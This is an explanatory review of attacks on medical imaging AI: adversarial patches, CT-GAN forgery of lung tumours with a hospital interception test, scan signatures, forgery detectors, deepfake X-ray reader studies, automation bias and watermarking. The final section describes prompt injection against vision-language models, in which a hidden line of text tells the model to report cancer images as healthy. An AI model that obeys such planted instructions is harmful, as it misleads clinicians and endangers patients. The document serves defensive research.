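ŷ is the answer the attacker wants, and A places the patch on image x at location l after a rotation and rescaling t. The average covers many images, locations and transformations, so the patch works in most of them. An attacker could also average over windows, resizing methods and compression settings, but the pattern would probably have to be stronger, making it easier to see or detect.

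Finlayson and colleagues also proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the model. The scanner computes a hash, a short code derived from the pixel values, as soon as it creates the image. Any later change to a pixel gives a different hash, so the hospital can check whether a file is still the original. The check doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy, and knowing about it doesn't help an attacker who can't also replace the stored hash. It must run on the original file, because even harmless resizing changes the hash. It also fails if the manipulation happens before the image is created. Their example is an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens. Every image would then contain the patch, and its hash would still match.

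## Tumours added to and removed from CT scans: a test in a working hospital

A radiologist who opens a scan with an adversarial perturbation still sees the disease. Forged anatomy removes that safeguard, because the radiologist and the software both receive a convincing but false image of the patient's body. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that automatically adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. They tested the altered scans on three radiologists and, with a hospital's permission, checked whether they could intercept scans on its network.

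### Rewriting a small cube of the scan

A lung nodule is a small, roundish lump of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer. A nodule appears on several neighbouring CT slices, so a forger has to change a volume, not just one image. A chest scan can contain more than 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), far more than a generative network could handle at once in 2019. CT-GAN therefore cuts out a cube 32 voxels on each side, blanks the middle, and uses a network to fill the hole so that it matches the surrounding tissue. It then blends the cube back into the scan.

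The network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which developers train as a contest between two networks. The generator, G, receives a cube with a hole in it, x*, and fills the hole. The discriminator, D, receives the same incomplete cube together with either the original, x, or the generator's version, and estimates the probability that the completed cube is the original. In its standard form, the training looks for

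min_G max_D E[log D(x*, x)] + E[log(1 − D(x*, G(x*)))]

Training adjusts D to raise this value, by pushing D's estimate towards 1 for originals and towards 0 for filled-in cubes. It adjusts G to lower the value, by producing cubes that D scores as originals. When training ends, the forger keeps only the generator, G.

Whether a generator adds or removes a nodule depends on its training images. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator only on cubes containing nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so it fills any hole with a nodule of about that size. They found 169 of these nodules in a free collection of 888 lung scans, and made 11,323 training samples by flipping, shifting and rotating the images. They trained another generator on places with nothing larger than 3 mm, so it fills the hole with harmless-looking lung. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

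Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a CT-GAN forgery changes a small part of the scan drastically and leaves the rest alone. A solid nodule is several hundred Hounsfield units denser than the air-filled lung around it. The forger doesn't need the diagnostic model's weights, or even to know which model the hospital uses. Rounding, resizing and compression can wipe out a faint pixel pattern, but they should leave a 10 mm nodule intact. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because a model that flags a realistic forged nodule has read the image correctly.

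### What the radiologists and the software missed

The test scans came from the same public collection as the training images. In the first round, radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 complete scans without knowing that some had been altered. The team had added nodules to 30 scans, removed every nodule from another 30, and left 20 untouched, half of which showed cancer. It also ran the scans through the lung-screening model that had won a million-dollar public competition in 2017.

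| Reader | Forged nodules: patients diagnosed with cancer | Nodules removed: patients whose cancer the reader missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening software | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with forged nodules (99%) and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the team had removed it (90%). On the untouched scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings and the software made none, so poor reading doesn't explain these errors. The paper's headline figure for removals is slightly higher, at 94%. The paper also describes the software as fooled every time, but the software still flagged four of the thirty patients whose nodules the team had removed.

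The radiologists thought that all of the forged nodules needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been removed.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with forged nodules and 87% of those with nodules removed. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, probably because those figures count the software as a fourth reader. The radiologists' rates correspond to 9 and 13 errors in 15 readings, and adding the software's readings would give 14 and 18 out of 20 if it got all five scans of each kind wrong.

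Warning the radiologists about the tampering helped them detect added nodules, partly because one radiologist noticed a recurring pattern in them, but it helped much less with removals. One radiologist identified two of the removals and the others identified none. The radiologists also reported a total of five removals in places that nobody had altered.

These percentages are rough because, with 15 readings per category, a single changed answer moves the rate by almost seven percentage points. The mix of cases was also artificial, since three quarters of the scans in the first round were forgeries. The near-total failure of unwarned readers seems the hardest result to dismiss, and radiologists normally work without such a warning.

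A simpler forgery was much less successful. The team pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans and asked one radiologist to separate them from ten genuine cancer scans. The radiologist recognised all ten forgeries but also called three genuine scans fake. The fairer comparison is with the radiologists who were warned about CT-GAN's forgeries, whom its added nodules still misled in about 60% of readings. Mirsky and colleagues instead cite CT-GAN's success "nearly every time", which was with readers who had no reason to suspect tampering.

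### What the hospital had left unprotected

In the hospital, the team tested whether an attacker could gain access to scans. It scanned a medical dummy, so it altered no patient's images, and intercepted the scan between the CT scanner and the PACS. The scan crossed the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that used TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The team could read the contents of the second copy despite the TLS. Other hospital software was sending passwords in plain text, and within ten minutes the team had the login details of more than 27 members of staff.

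Properly configured encryption between the scanner and the PACS would have stopped the interception. With TLS, the receiving machine proves its identity with a certificate, and the sender may have to do the same. The two machines then agree on secret keys, encrypt the data and attach a check value to each block. A device in between could read only scrambled data, and if it changed anything, the check would fail and the receiver would reject the block. TLS protects the scan only in transit, so it would not detect changes made before the scan was sent or after it reached the archive.

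In *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing on the study, the US health department also recommended network access control, which refuses connections from unknown devices, and dividing the network into segments. Neither measure replaces encryption, because neither protects the contents of scans sent over a trusted connection.

The hospital's lack of encryption was not unusual. Its PACS supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers didn't turn on encryption because "it is not common practice", and that some of its systems couldn't encrypt at all. Older scanners and databases often make encryption difficult, and some hospitals assume that a PACS with no direct internet connection doesn't need it. According to *Security*, a page from the maintainers of the DICOM standard, DICOM defines how to encrypt a transfer but doesn't require it. Eichelberg and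 colleagues point out that a hospital can add encryption to an old scanner by placing a gateway beside it, so the scanner's age alone is a weak reason not to encrypt.

### Signing the scan

A digital signature stays with the file after the transfer ends. Unlike the plain hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, it depends on a secret key, so an attacker can't simply replace it along with the image. Under the current standard, DICOM (2026), the signing machine computes a hash of the data and encrypts it with a private RSA key. Leaving out the padding, the signature s of a hash h is

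s = hᵈ mod n

and a receiver accepts it if sᵉ mod n = h. The numbers n and e are public, and only the signer has d. ("Mod n" means the remainder after division by n.) With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a scan whose hash is 5 gets the signature 14, because 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone can check that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. If someone alters the scan and its hash becomes 6, the old signature fails, and making a new one takes d. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so in practice an attacker can't work out d from the public numbers.

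DICOM defines signatures for different purposes. A creator signature comes from the machine that made the image, and DICOM (2024) describes it as a lifetime check that nobody has altered the pixels since. An authorisation signature identifies a technician or physician, whom the system recognises through a login or smart card (DICOM, 2026), and shows that someone used that person's credentials to approve the data. Neither signature proves that the image shows the patient's actual anatomy.

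Digitally signing scans can't help if an attacker controls the scanner. The computer that runs a CT scanner is typically a Windows PC, and in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws, including built-in passwords, in one manufacturer's scanners. Malicious software on that computer could add a nodule before the scan is signed. The scanner would then sign the forged image with its real key, and the file would pass every later signature check. Keeping the key on a separate secure chip would prevent its theft, but the chip would still sign whatever image the computer sent it. Because of the signature, a second hospital that received the forged scan would have more reason to trust it than an unsigned one.

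An attacker who reaches a scan after it has been signed can also simply delete the signature. During a changeover, the archive would hold both signed and unsigned images for years, so an unsigned scan would look ordinary. An expert panel led by the radiologist Benoit Desjardins therefore advised that receiving systems should check signatures and warn when one is missing, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*. The warning is useful only once nearly every scanner in the hospital signs its images. Before that, it would appear on most scans and staff would learn to ignore it.

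DICOM has included signatures since 2001, yet Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used them. Eichelberg and colleagues say this is because buyers and manufacturers are waiting for each other. Very few scanners can sign images, so a hospital gains little by demanding the feature in one new machine, and manufacturers see no demand. The viewing software has to support signatures too. A hospital would also have to issue, renew and revoke certificates for every device, and in 2020 there was no widely accepted standard for doing this in a PACS. Signatures stay trustworthy for only a few years, after which someone has to re-sign the archive or rely on certified timestamps.

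One proposed shortcut is a small computer beside the scanner that signs each image and passes it on. This would bring old scanners into the system but would leave the scanner and the cable to the signing computer unprotected.

Digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the pixels, are harder to remove than signatures, but they degrade the image slightly and no standard exists for them. Eichelberg and colleagues also warn that if only some training images carry a watermark, an AI model could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

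### Recalls and guidance since 2025

The clearest recent security recall involved exposed login credentials, a much more ordinary weakness than a forged tumour. In June 2025, GE HealthCare recalled every lot of its Centricity PACS workstation software because people could identify the service credentials, according to Health Canada's *Centricity™ PACS Workstation*. The regulator classified the recall as Type II, the middle of its three risk classes. Encrypting the network does not stop someone who logs in with a valid service password. A signature made at the scanner would at least reveal any change to the pixels, if the viewing software checked it.

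FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026) attributes the June 2026 recall to a software fault, unrelated to security, that could leave thumbnails from one patient's study on screen while another patient's study was open. The recall affected 53 units, and the manufacturer told customers to turn off automatic refreshing until an update arrived. The fault endangers patients in a similar way to a swapped scan, but neither encryption nor signatures would reveal it, because every image is authentic and only the display is wrong.

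In August 2025, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published a joint white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). It replaces their 2019 practice parameter on the privacy and security of electronic records. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, its advice includes encrypting data, closing unused ports, allowing only approved applications to run, and organising response teams before an attack. For AI and cloud systems, it recommends encryption, checks on suppliers and monitoring for adversarial threats, according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*.

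Most of this is aimed at ransomware and data theft, which seems the right priority. Keen's *Radiology vs. ransomware* reports that the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025. Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, told the society's 2026 meeting that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to establish without data. Nobody knows how often, if ever, an attacker has altered a patient's scan, and a successful forgery would not appear in these counts.

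Replacing vulnerable equipment will be slow. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) cites the white paper's figure of seven to ten years for a scanner's average life, so one installed today without support for signatures could still be running in the mid-2030s. US cybersecurity requirements apply mainly when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device, and do less to protect scanners already in hospitals.

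### Detecting forged CT and MRI scans

If a hospital can't rely on signatures, it can look for evidence of tampering in the image itself. Generators leave faint traces in texture and noise, and software can learn to recognise them. Methods made for photographs don't transfer easily to CT scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise pattern. It failed on their forgeries because the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into a CT image changes the noise.

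A detector can also learn the traces of one generator and miss those of another. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training a detector on forgeries from one method and testing it on three others. The detector divides each slice into small overlapping patches, weights each patch by how much it contributes to the decision, and then weights the slices in the same way. Developers need only label each training scan as genuine or altered, without marking where the alteration is. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

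| Trained on | Tested on pix2pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion | Tested on CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | – | 91.6 | 99.3 | 88.4 |
| CycleGAN | 97.1 | – | 98.3 | 94.2 |
| Diffusion | 98.7 | 90.1 | – | 90.5 |
| CT-GAN | 85.1 | 86.4 | 84.2 | – |

The average is 92.0, compared with 82.9 for the best of the older detectors that the team retrained on the same data. Results depend heavily on which forgeries the detector is trained on, and training on CT-GAN forgeries gave the worst results. Although CT-GAN is built on pix2pix, a detector trained on either one did relatively poorly on the other, so tools with similar designs don't necessarily leave similar traces. HexMIL also maps the suspicious area. The map's peak fell inside the altered region about 71% of the time, which would give a radiologist a place to start looking.

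An AUC of 92 is not yet good enough for a hospital alarm. HexMIL splits a long scan into blocks of 32 slices and uses the highest score from any block. A 600-slice scan has 19 blocks, so if each clean block had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 17% of clean scans would trigger one. Reducing that rate would require a much stricter threshold, which would make the detector miss more forgeries.

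All of HexMIL's scans were chest CTs from a single collection, which Mirsky and colleagues also used. Pontorno and colleagues say that its performance on other body parts, at other hospitals and on MRI has yet to be verified. A detector could learn the noise of the scanners it was trained on and mistake genuine scans from an unfamiliar machine for forgeries. *The K-Space Signature* (2026) tests for this by keeping some scanners and some generators out of the training data, and reports that its detector remained robust.

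*MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on four sets of forgeries from unfamiliar generators, while older detectors became substantially less accurate. But two of the sets contained only fakes, so the researchers added genuine chest X-rays from a separate collection. A detector could score well on those two partly by recognising which collection an image came from. Larger test sets are becoming available. *CTForensics* (2026) has 75,990 images and covers ten generators, while *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six types of medical image and reports a detector that outperformed human experts. Both concern AI-generated images more broadly, a category that also includes entirely synthetic radiographs.

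The evidence for MRI is weaker. Ali, Basha and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles*, report 91.5% accuracy on a set of 1,378 scans, some with tumours added or removed. They also report an AUC of only 0.80, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy because the set had almost equal numbers of genuine and altered scans. More than half of the genuine scans came from an Alzheimer's disease project, so the detector may have learned to tell scans with tumours from scans without them. The team drew its test scans at random from the same pool as the training scans, so the results are little evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar forgery methods.

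Detectors have particular trouble with removed tumours, as the radiologists did. Pontorno and colleagues note that one earlier method, which needs no examples of forgeries, works well on added tumours but poorly on removed ones, because the filled-in area is statistically close to healthy tissue. Like attackers who use pixel changes, forgers can also adapt to a published detector. They can do this by adding it to the GAN's training.

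Evidence from outside the altered file is harder to forge. Desjardins's panel advises doctors who suspect tampering to compare the scan with earlier ones and with the patient's history, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology hacking experts offer 3 steps for physicians to cybersecure their practices*. This comparison works best against removals, where the detectors are weakest. If a tumour was obvious six months ago and has disappeared without treatment, that should prompt a repeat scan. The comparison works less well against an added nodule, which could be new, and not at all for a patient at a first screening, who has no earlier scan.

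## Forged radiographs and whether radiologists notice

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had to collect scans of real nodules and train a network on them to build CT-GAN. Forging a medical image now takes much less work, because anyone with access to a general image generator can describe a broken wrist and get an X-ray of one. A dishonest insurance claimant doesn't need to break into a hospital network, because claimants supply the evidence themselves.

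*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026) tested whether radiologists notice when an X-ray is entirely synthetic. CT-GAN, by contrast, altered a small part of a real patient's scan.

### What 17 radiologists noticed

The radiologists worked at 12 centres in six countries and had between 0 and 40 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). They read two sets of X-rays, 264 images in total, half of them real. The first set had 154 images of various body parts, with fakes from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The second had 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, an open-source generator that Stanford researchers developed for chest images.

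At first the radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the quality of the 154 images in the first set and gave a diagnosis for each. When the team asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

The 41% figure is a share of radiologists, but *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an ethics article, and a press release from AI or Not, a company that sells a detector, both misreport it as a share of images. The actual result is arguably more worrying, because ten radiologists each looked at 77 fakes, wrote diagnoses for them, and did not report any as AI-generated, even when asked about oddities.

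The team then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort real from fake. Their mean accuracy was 75% on the first set, where guessing would give 50%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen chest X-rays the mean was 70%, which was not clearly different from the first result.

*Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) tested four language models on the same task. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 85.1%, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o dropped to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so part of its lead probably came from judging its own output. No model caught every fake in either set. All four models now have successors, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

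The radiologists most often mentioned overly smooth bones with an outer layer of even thickness (in 47% of cases), followed by uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman said in the press release that the fakes "often look too perfect", with very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often broke only one side of the bone.

Years of experience made no measurable difference to how well radiologists detected fakes, probably because they learn to recognise disease and to ignore irrelevant features such as image grain, where a generator's mistakes tend to show. Nobody tells them afterwards which X-rays were synthetic, either. Musculoskeletal radiologists did significantly better than other specialists, perhaps because they know the fine texture of bone, where the most common flaws appeared.

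In a larger survey with similar results, Cronshaw and Williams showed 20 synthetic and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. The radiologists recognised 75% of the fakes and 83% of the real images. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI affected the results, but radiologists with a relevant specialist interest were right slightly more often (80.7% against 76.9%). The radiologists recognised 91% of the X-rays but only 70% of the CT images, and just 24% correctly classified the most convincing fake, a head CT. With only 20 fakes, one or two images like that can shift the results for a whole type of scan.

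### Adding a disease to a healthy person's X-ray

The GPT-4o images date from 2025, and generators have improved since. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested two newer generators, from OpenAI and Google, in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026). They made 1,280 fake chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia, and mixed them with 320 real X-rays of the same conditions. Four radiologists judged each image on its own. They correctly identified 45% of the fakes and 92.4% of the real images.

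Half of the fakes came from a written description alone, and the radiologists caught 56% of these. For the other half, the team gave the generator a real X-ray of a healthy person and told it to add the disease. The radiologists caught 34% of those, and 30% of the ones made with OpenAI's generator. Most of each image copies real anatomy and noise, so the generator has fewer chances to make mistakes. This method is also more useful for fraud, because a healthy person could start from their own X-ray.

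The radiologists did much better when they could compare a fake with a real X-ray. The team showed each radiologist the edited X-rays they had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's, while guessing would have scored 50%. The two most experienced radiologists scored above 90% with both generators, and the other two scored between 61% and 79%. Experience may therefore help when there is a real image to compare, but four people are too few to be sure.

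An insurer usually has no such comparison image, but a hospital often has the patient's earlier X-rays. None of these tests gave radiologists a patient's history or earlier scans, so the results probably understate how many fakes a hospital could catch. Wang and colleagues also showed radiologists square images in ordinary picture formats instead of DICOM files, so their results may not match detection at work. However, the radiologists were asked whether each image was fake, which hardly anyone asks in an ordinary clinic.

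### Why rare fakes are harder to catch

Half of the images in Tordjman and colleagues' study were fake, as were 80% of those in Wang and colleagues' study. If an archive of 100,000 X-rays contained only ten fakes, radiologists performing at the rates Wang and colleagues measured would catch four or five of them and wrongly suspect about 7,600 genuine X-rays. About one in 1,700 of the X-rays they suspected would be fake.

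The rates in the GPT-4o test give an even worse result. Tordjman and colleagues report that radiologists missed one fake in five. With 75% overall accuracy and equal numbers of real and fake images, that implies they called about 30% of the real images fake. At those rates, radiologists checking the same archive would catch eight of the ten fakes but also suspect about 30,000 genuine X-rays.

No radiology department could investigate that many false alarms. Radiologists would learn to call an image fake only when it looked very odd, which would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of fakes in their test may have affected how alert the radiologists were and how readily they called an image fake.

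Checks make more sense where fraud is common. If 5% of the X-rays in a batch of suspicious insurance claims were fake, about one in four suspicions would be correct, based on the rates in Wang and colleagues' test. That would be enough to justify asking the hospital for the original file.

### The Pittsburgh mammogram study

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested edited mammograms on both an AI model and radiologists. The study used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had cancer. The researchers trained a model to recognise cancer and two GAN generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and the other to remove it from diseased ones.

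On 438 untouched test images, the model correctly classified 44 of 74 with cancer and 319 of 364 without. The team then tested it on edited versions of the 363 images it had classified correctly. The model classified 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed as healthy, and 209 of the 319 images with cancer inserted as cancerous. The edits therefore changed its classification of 69.1% of the images. As with CT-GAN, this figure reflects the quality of the forgeries as much as any weakness in the model.

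Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake. They first looked at 100 mammograms they knew were real, then at another 100 that were also all real, although they were not told this. Three of the five recognised only 53% to 60% of the second hundred as real. The team had shrunk all the images to roughly half their original height and width, which may have made genuine ones look odd.

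The main test used 436 images, half of them fake. Afterwards the radiologists studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its forged version and the difference between the two side by side. They then judged 440 new images. The table gives the results before and after this training.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised before | Fakes recognised after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
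|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

The study's best-known result, a detection rate of 29% to 71% before training, applies to generators that are now five years out of date. The radiologists also didn't have to diagnose anything, so the study doesn't show how often missed tampering would have led them to treat the wrong women.

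After the training, the radiologists on average recognised three percentage points more of the fakes but five points fewer of the real images, so their overall accuracy stayed at about 64%. Zhou and colleagues thought the training showed promise, but these averages give little support for that. Two of the radiologists became better at finding fakes, though one of them also began rejecting half of the real mammograms. The least experienced radiologist became much worse.

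### When the scan is genuine and the AI is wrong

Noticing that an image is fake is a different task from overruling an AI that has misread a genuine one. People who say that a radiologist in the loop makes AI safe often confuse the two.

The radiologist's task depends on the type of manipulation. A forged tumour misleads both the AI and the radiologist, so the radiologist would have to recognise the forgery without a disagreement to alert them. An adversarial perturbation leaves the disease visible, so the radiologist only has to trust the image over the AI. Zhou and colleagues expected this to be easy because the AI's answer wouldn't match what the image shows.

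Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that radiologists using AI systems would notice forged radiographs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

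In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grading that determines the next step in the patient's care. The supposed AI suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and the wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

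*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag et al., 2026) reports a similar test on 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next. The table shows how often each group was correct.

| Study | Readers | Correct when the AI advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
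|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early trainees (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, unlike in the tests with fake images, probably because overruling a wrong reading takes the diagnostic skill that radiologists practise every day. But when the advice was wrong, even the very experienced group in the mammogram experiment, who averaged over 15 years' practice, chose the wrong category more than half the time.

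These drops probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Correct advice helps readers, so the gap between the columns combines that help with the harm from wrong advice. Neither result shows how the same readers would have done without advice. A good product should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But the advanced trainees' near-perfect resistance came from written cases that already described the suspicious features, so the trainees didn't have to find them in an image.

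Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided several of these problems by using a commercial product and comparing radiologists' readings with and without it. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on MRI scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans both ways, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm.

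Without the software, radiologists in their first year of brain imaging were certain these harmless spots were clear in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Board-certified radiologists were certain in 18 readings without the software and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while neuroradiologists were certain in 19 both times. Most of the ratings that rose were for arteries the same radiologist had confidently called normal without the software.

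However, the software also raised the least experienced group's sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Junior radiologists would therefore lose the most if they were not allowed to use it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes the same point about chest X-rays.

Kim and colleagues tested false alarms, but an attacker who hides a disease needs the radiologist to accept a false all-clear. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older evidence on this, an experiment in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without it. Many radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study also assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, so they worried little about missed findings.

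Part of this is ordinary deference to advice, whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the software's output.

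Dratsch suggested several safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including showing the AI's confidence and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores may help with ordinary errors but could make an attack more persuasive. In the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, the chest X-ray model averaged 100% confidence in its wrong answers. Accountability can also backfire, since two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they didn't believe in, for fear of being sued.

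A stricter rule would have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. This should protect against a false all-clear, because the disease would already be in the record when the AI missed it, but it would not protect against a forged image. Radiologists would also probably lose much of the time that the software saves. In Kim and colleagues' study, where the radiologists looked at the AI's marks first, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

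### Training, watermarks and detectors

The Pittsburgh results suggest that showing radiologists examples of fakes isn't enough. Tordjman and colleagues have published their images with interactive quizzes, which give feedback on each answer and might work better, although nobody has shown this yet. The signs of a fake also change, and according to Hall, the team concedes that updates to the generators may remove the flaws its radiologists noticed. A radiologist who has learned that smooth bones mean a fake might then too readily trust a newer fake with realistic bones.

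An image generator can add a hidden watermark to every image it makes, so that software can recognise the image later. In May 2026 OpenAI adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, alongside C2PA, an open standard for recording an image's origin in its metadata. OpenAI says metadata can hold more information but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company offers a public checking tool, and since July organisations can build the check into their own systems. An insurer could therefore screen every X-ray a claimant submits, which would catch careless fraud cheaply.

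The check works only if the generator added a watermark. As The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes, OpenAI's measures don't cover images from other companies' tools. A forger can also run an open-source generator such as RoentGen on a private computer and leave the watermark out. So although a watermark is good evidence that AI made or edited an image, the lack of one is only weak evidence that the image is real. Forgers can also try to remove a watermark, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's system, calls building one that resists attack "an extremely challenging problem".

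Someone could also make a genuine image look AI-generated by adding a watermark to it. *Reject and Report* (2026) explains that some watermarking schemes, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, put the same pattern in every image. An attacker can average many of these images to blur out their contents and leave the pattern. A defendant in a malpractice case could then add that pattern to the patient's real X-ray and argue that the X-ray is fake. Scanner signatures avoid this problem because they mark genuine images, but few scanners can add them.

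Automated detectors don't depend on the forger's cooperation, but they tend to do worse on images from generators they weren't trained on. *MedForge* aims to address this with 60,000 X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs edited with ten general-purpose image editors. Its detector marks the suspicious area before giving a verdict, so a radiologist can check that area and disagree. While refining its prompts, the team used Gemini models, not doctors, to judge whether the edits looked right, so some of the forgeries may be easier to catch than a skilled forger's.

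Companies claim much higher accuracy. AI or Not announced that its product detected 100% of fake X-rays in a test, with 95% accuracy overall. That result justifies a hospital or insurer trying the product on its own images, but not relying on it. If half the test images were real, the product wrongly flagged 10% of them as fake. At that rate, in the archive of 100,000 X-rays with ten fakes, it would flag all ten along with about 10,000 genuine X-rays that someone would have to clear.

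## Instructions hidden in images: attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models read the words in an image as well as the image itself, so a person who can write on a scan or in the accompanying text may be able to tell the model what to report. This attack, called prompt injection, can take just one typed sentence, whereas an adversarial perturbation takes computing to find and a forged tumour takes an image generator.

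### Eighteen cancers and one sentence

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Nine images showed the liver, three each from CT, MRI and ultrasound. The other nine were three photographs of melanomas, three endoscopy pictures and three microscope slides. The team tested four models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Reka Core. They also tried Google's Gemini 1.5, but its safeguards blocked radiology images.

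The team asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template. They injected a sentence instructing the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. They put this sentence in the prompt, in the image, or in a separate image shown to the model first. The text in the images was easy to read, tiny, or dark grey on black. The dark grey letters were only 17 of 256 grey levels brighter than their background, so a radiologist would probably overlook them at normal screen brightness.

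| Model (all 2024) | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Every patient had cancer, so a model that called everything healthy would have missed 100% of cases, and GPT-4o and Reka Core came close to that under injection. The models also performed poorly without any injection. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed one cancer in six, although the team had picked images in which the disease looked highly suspicious.

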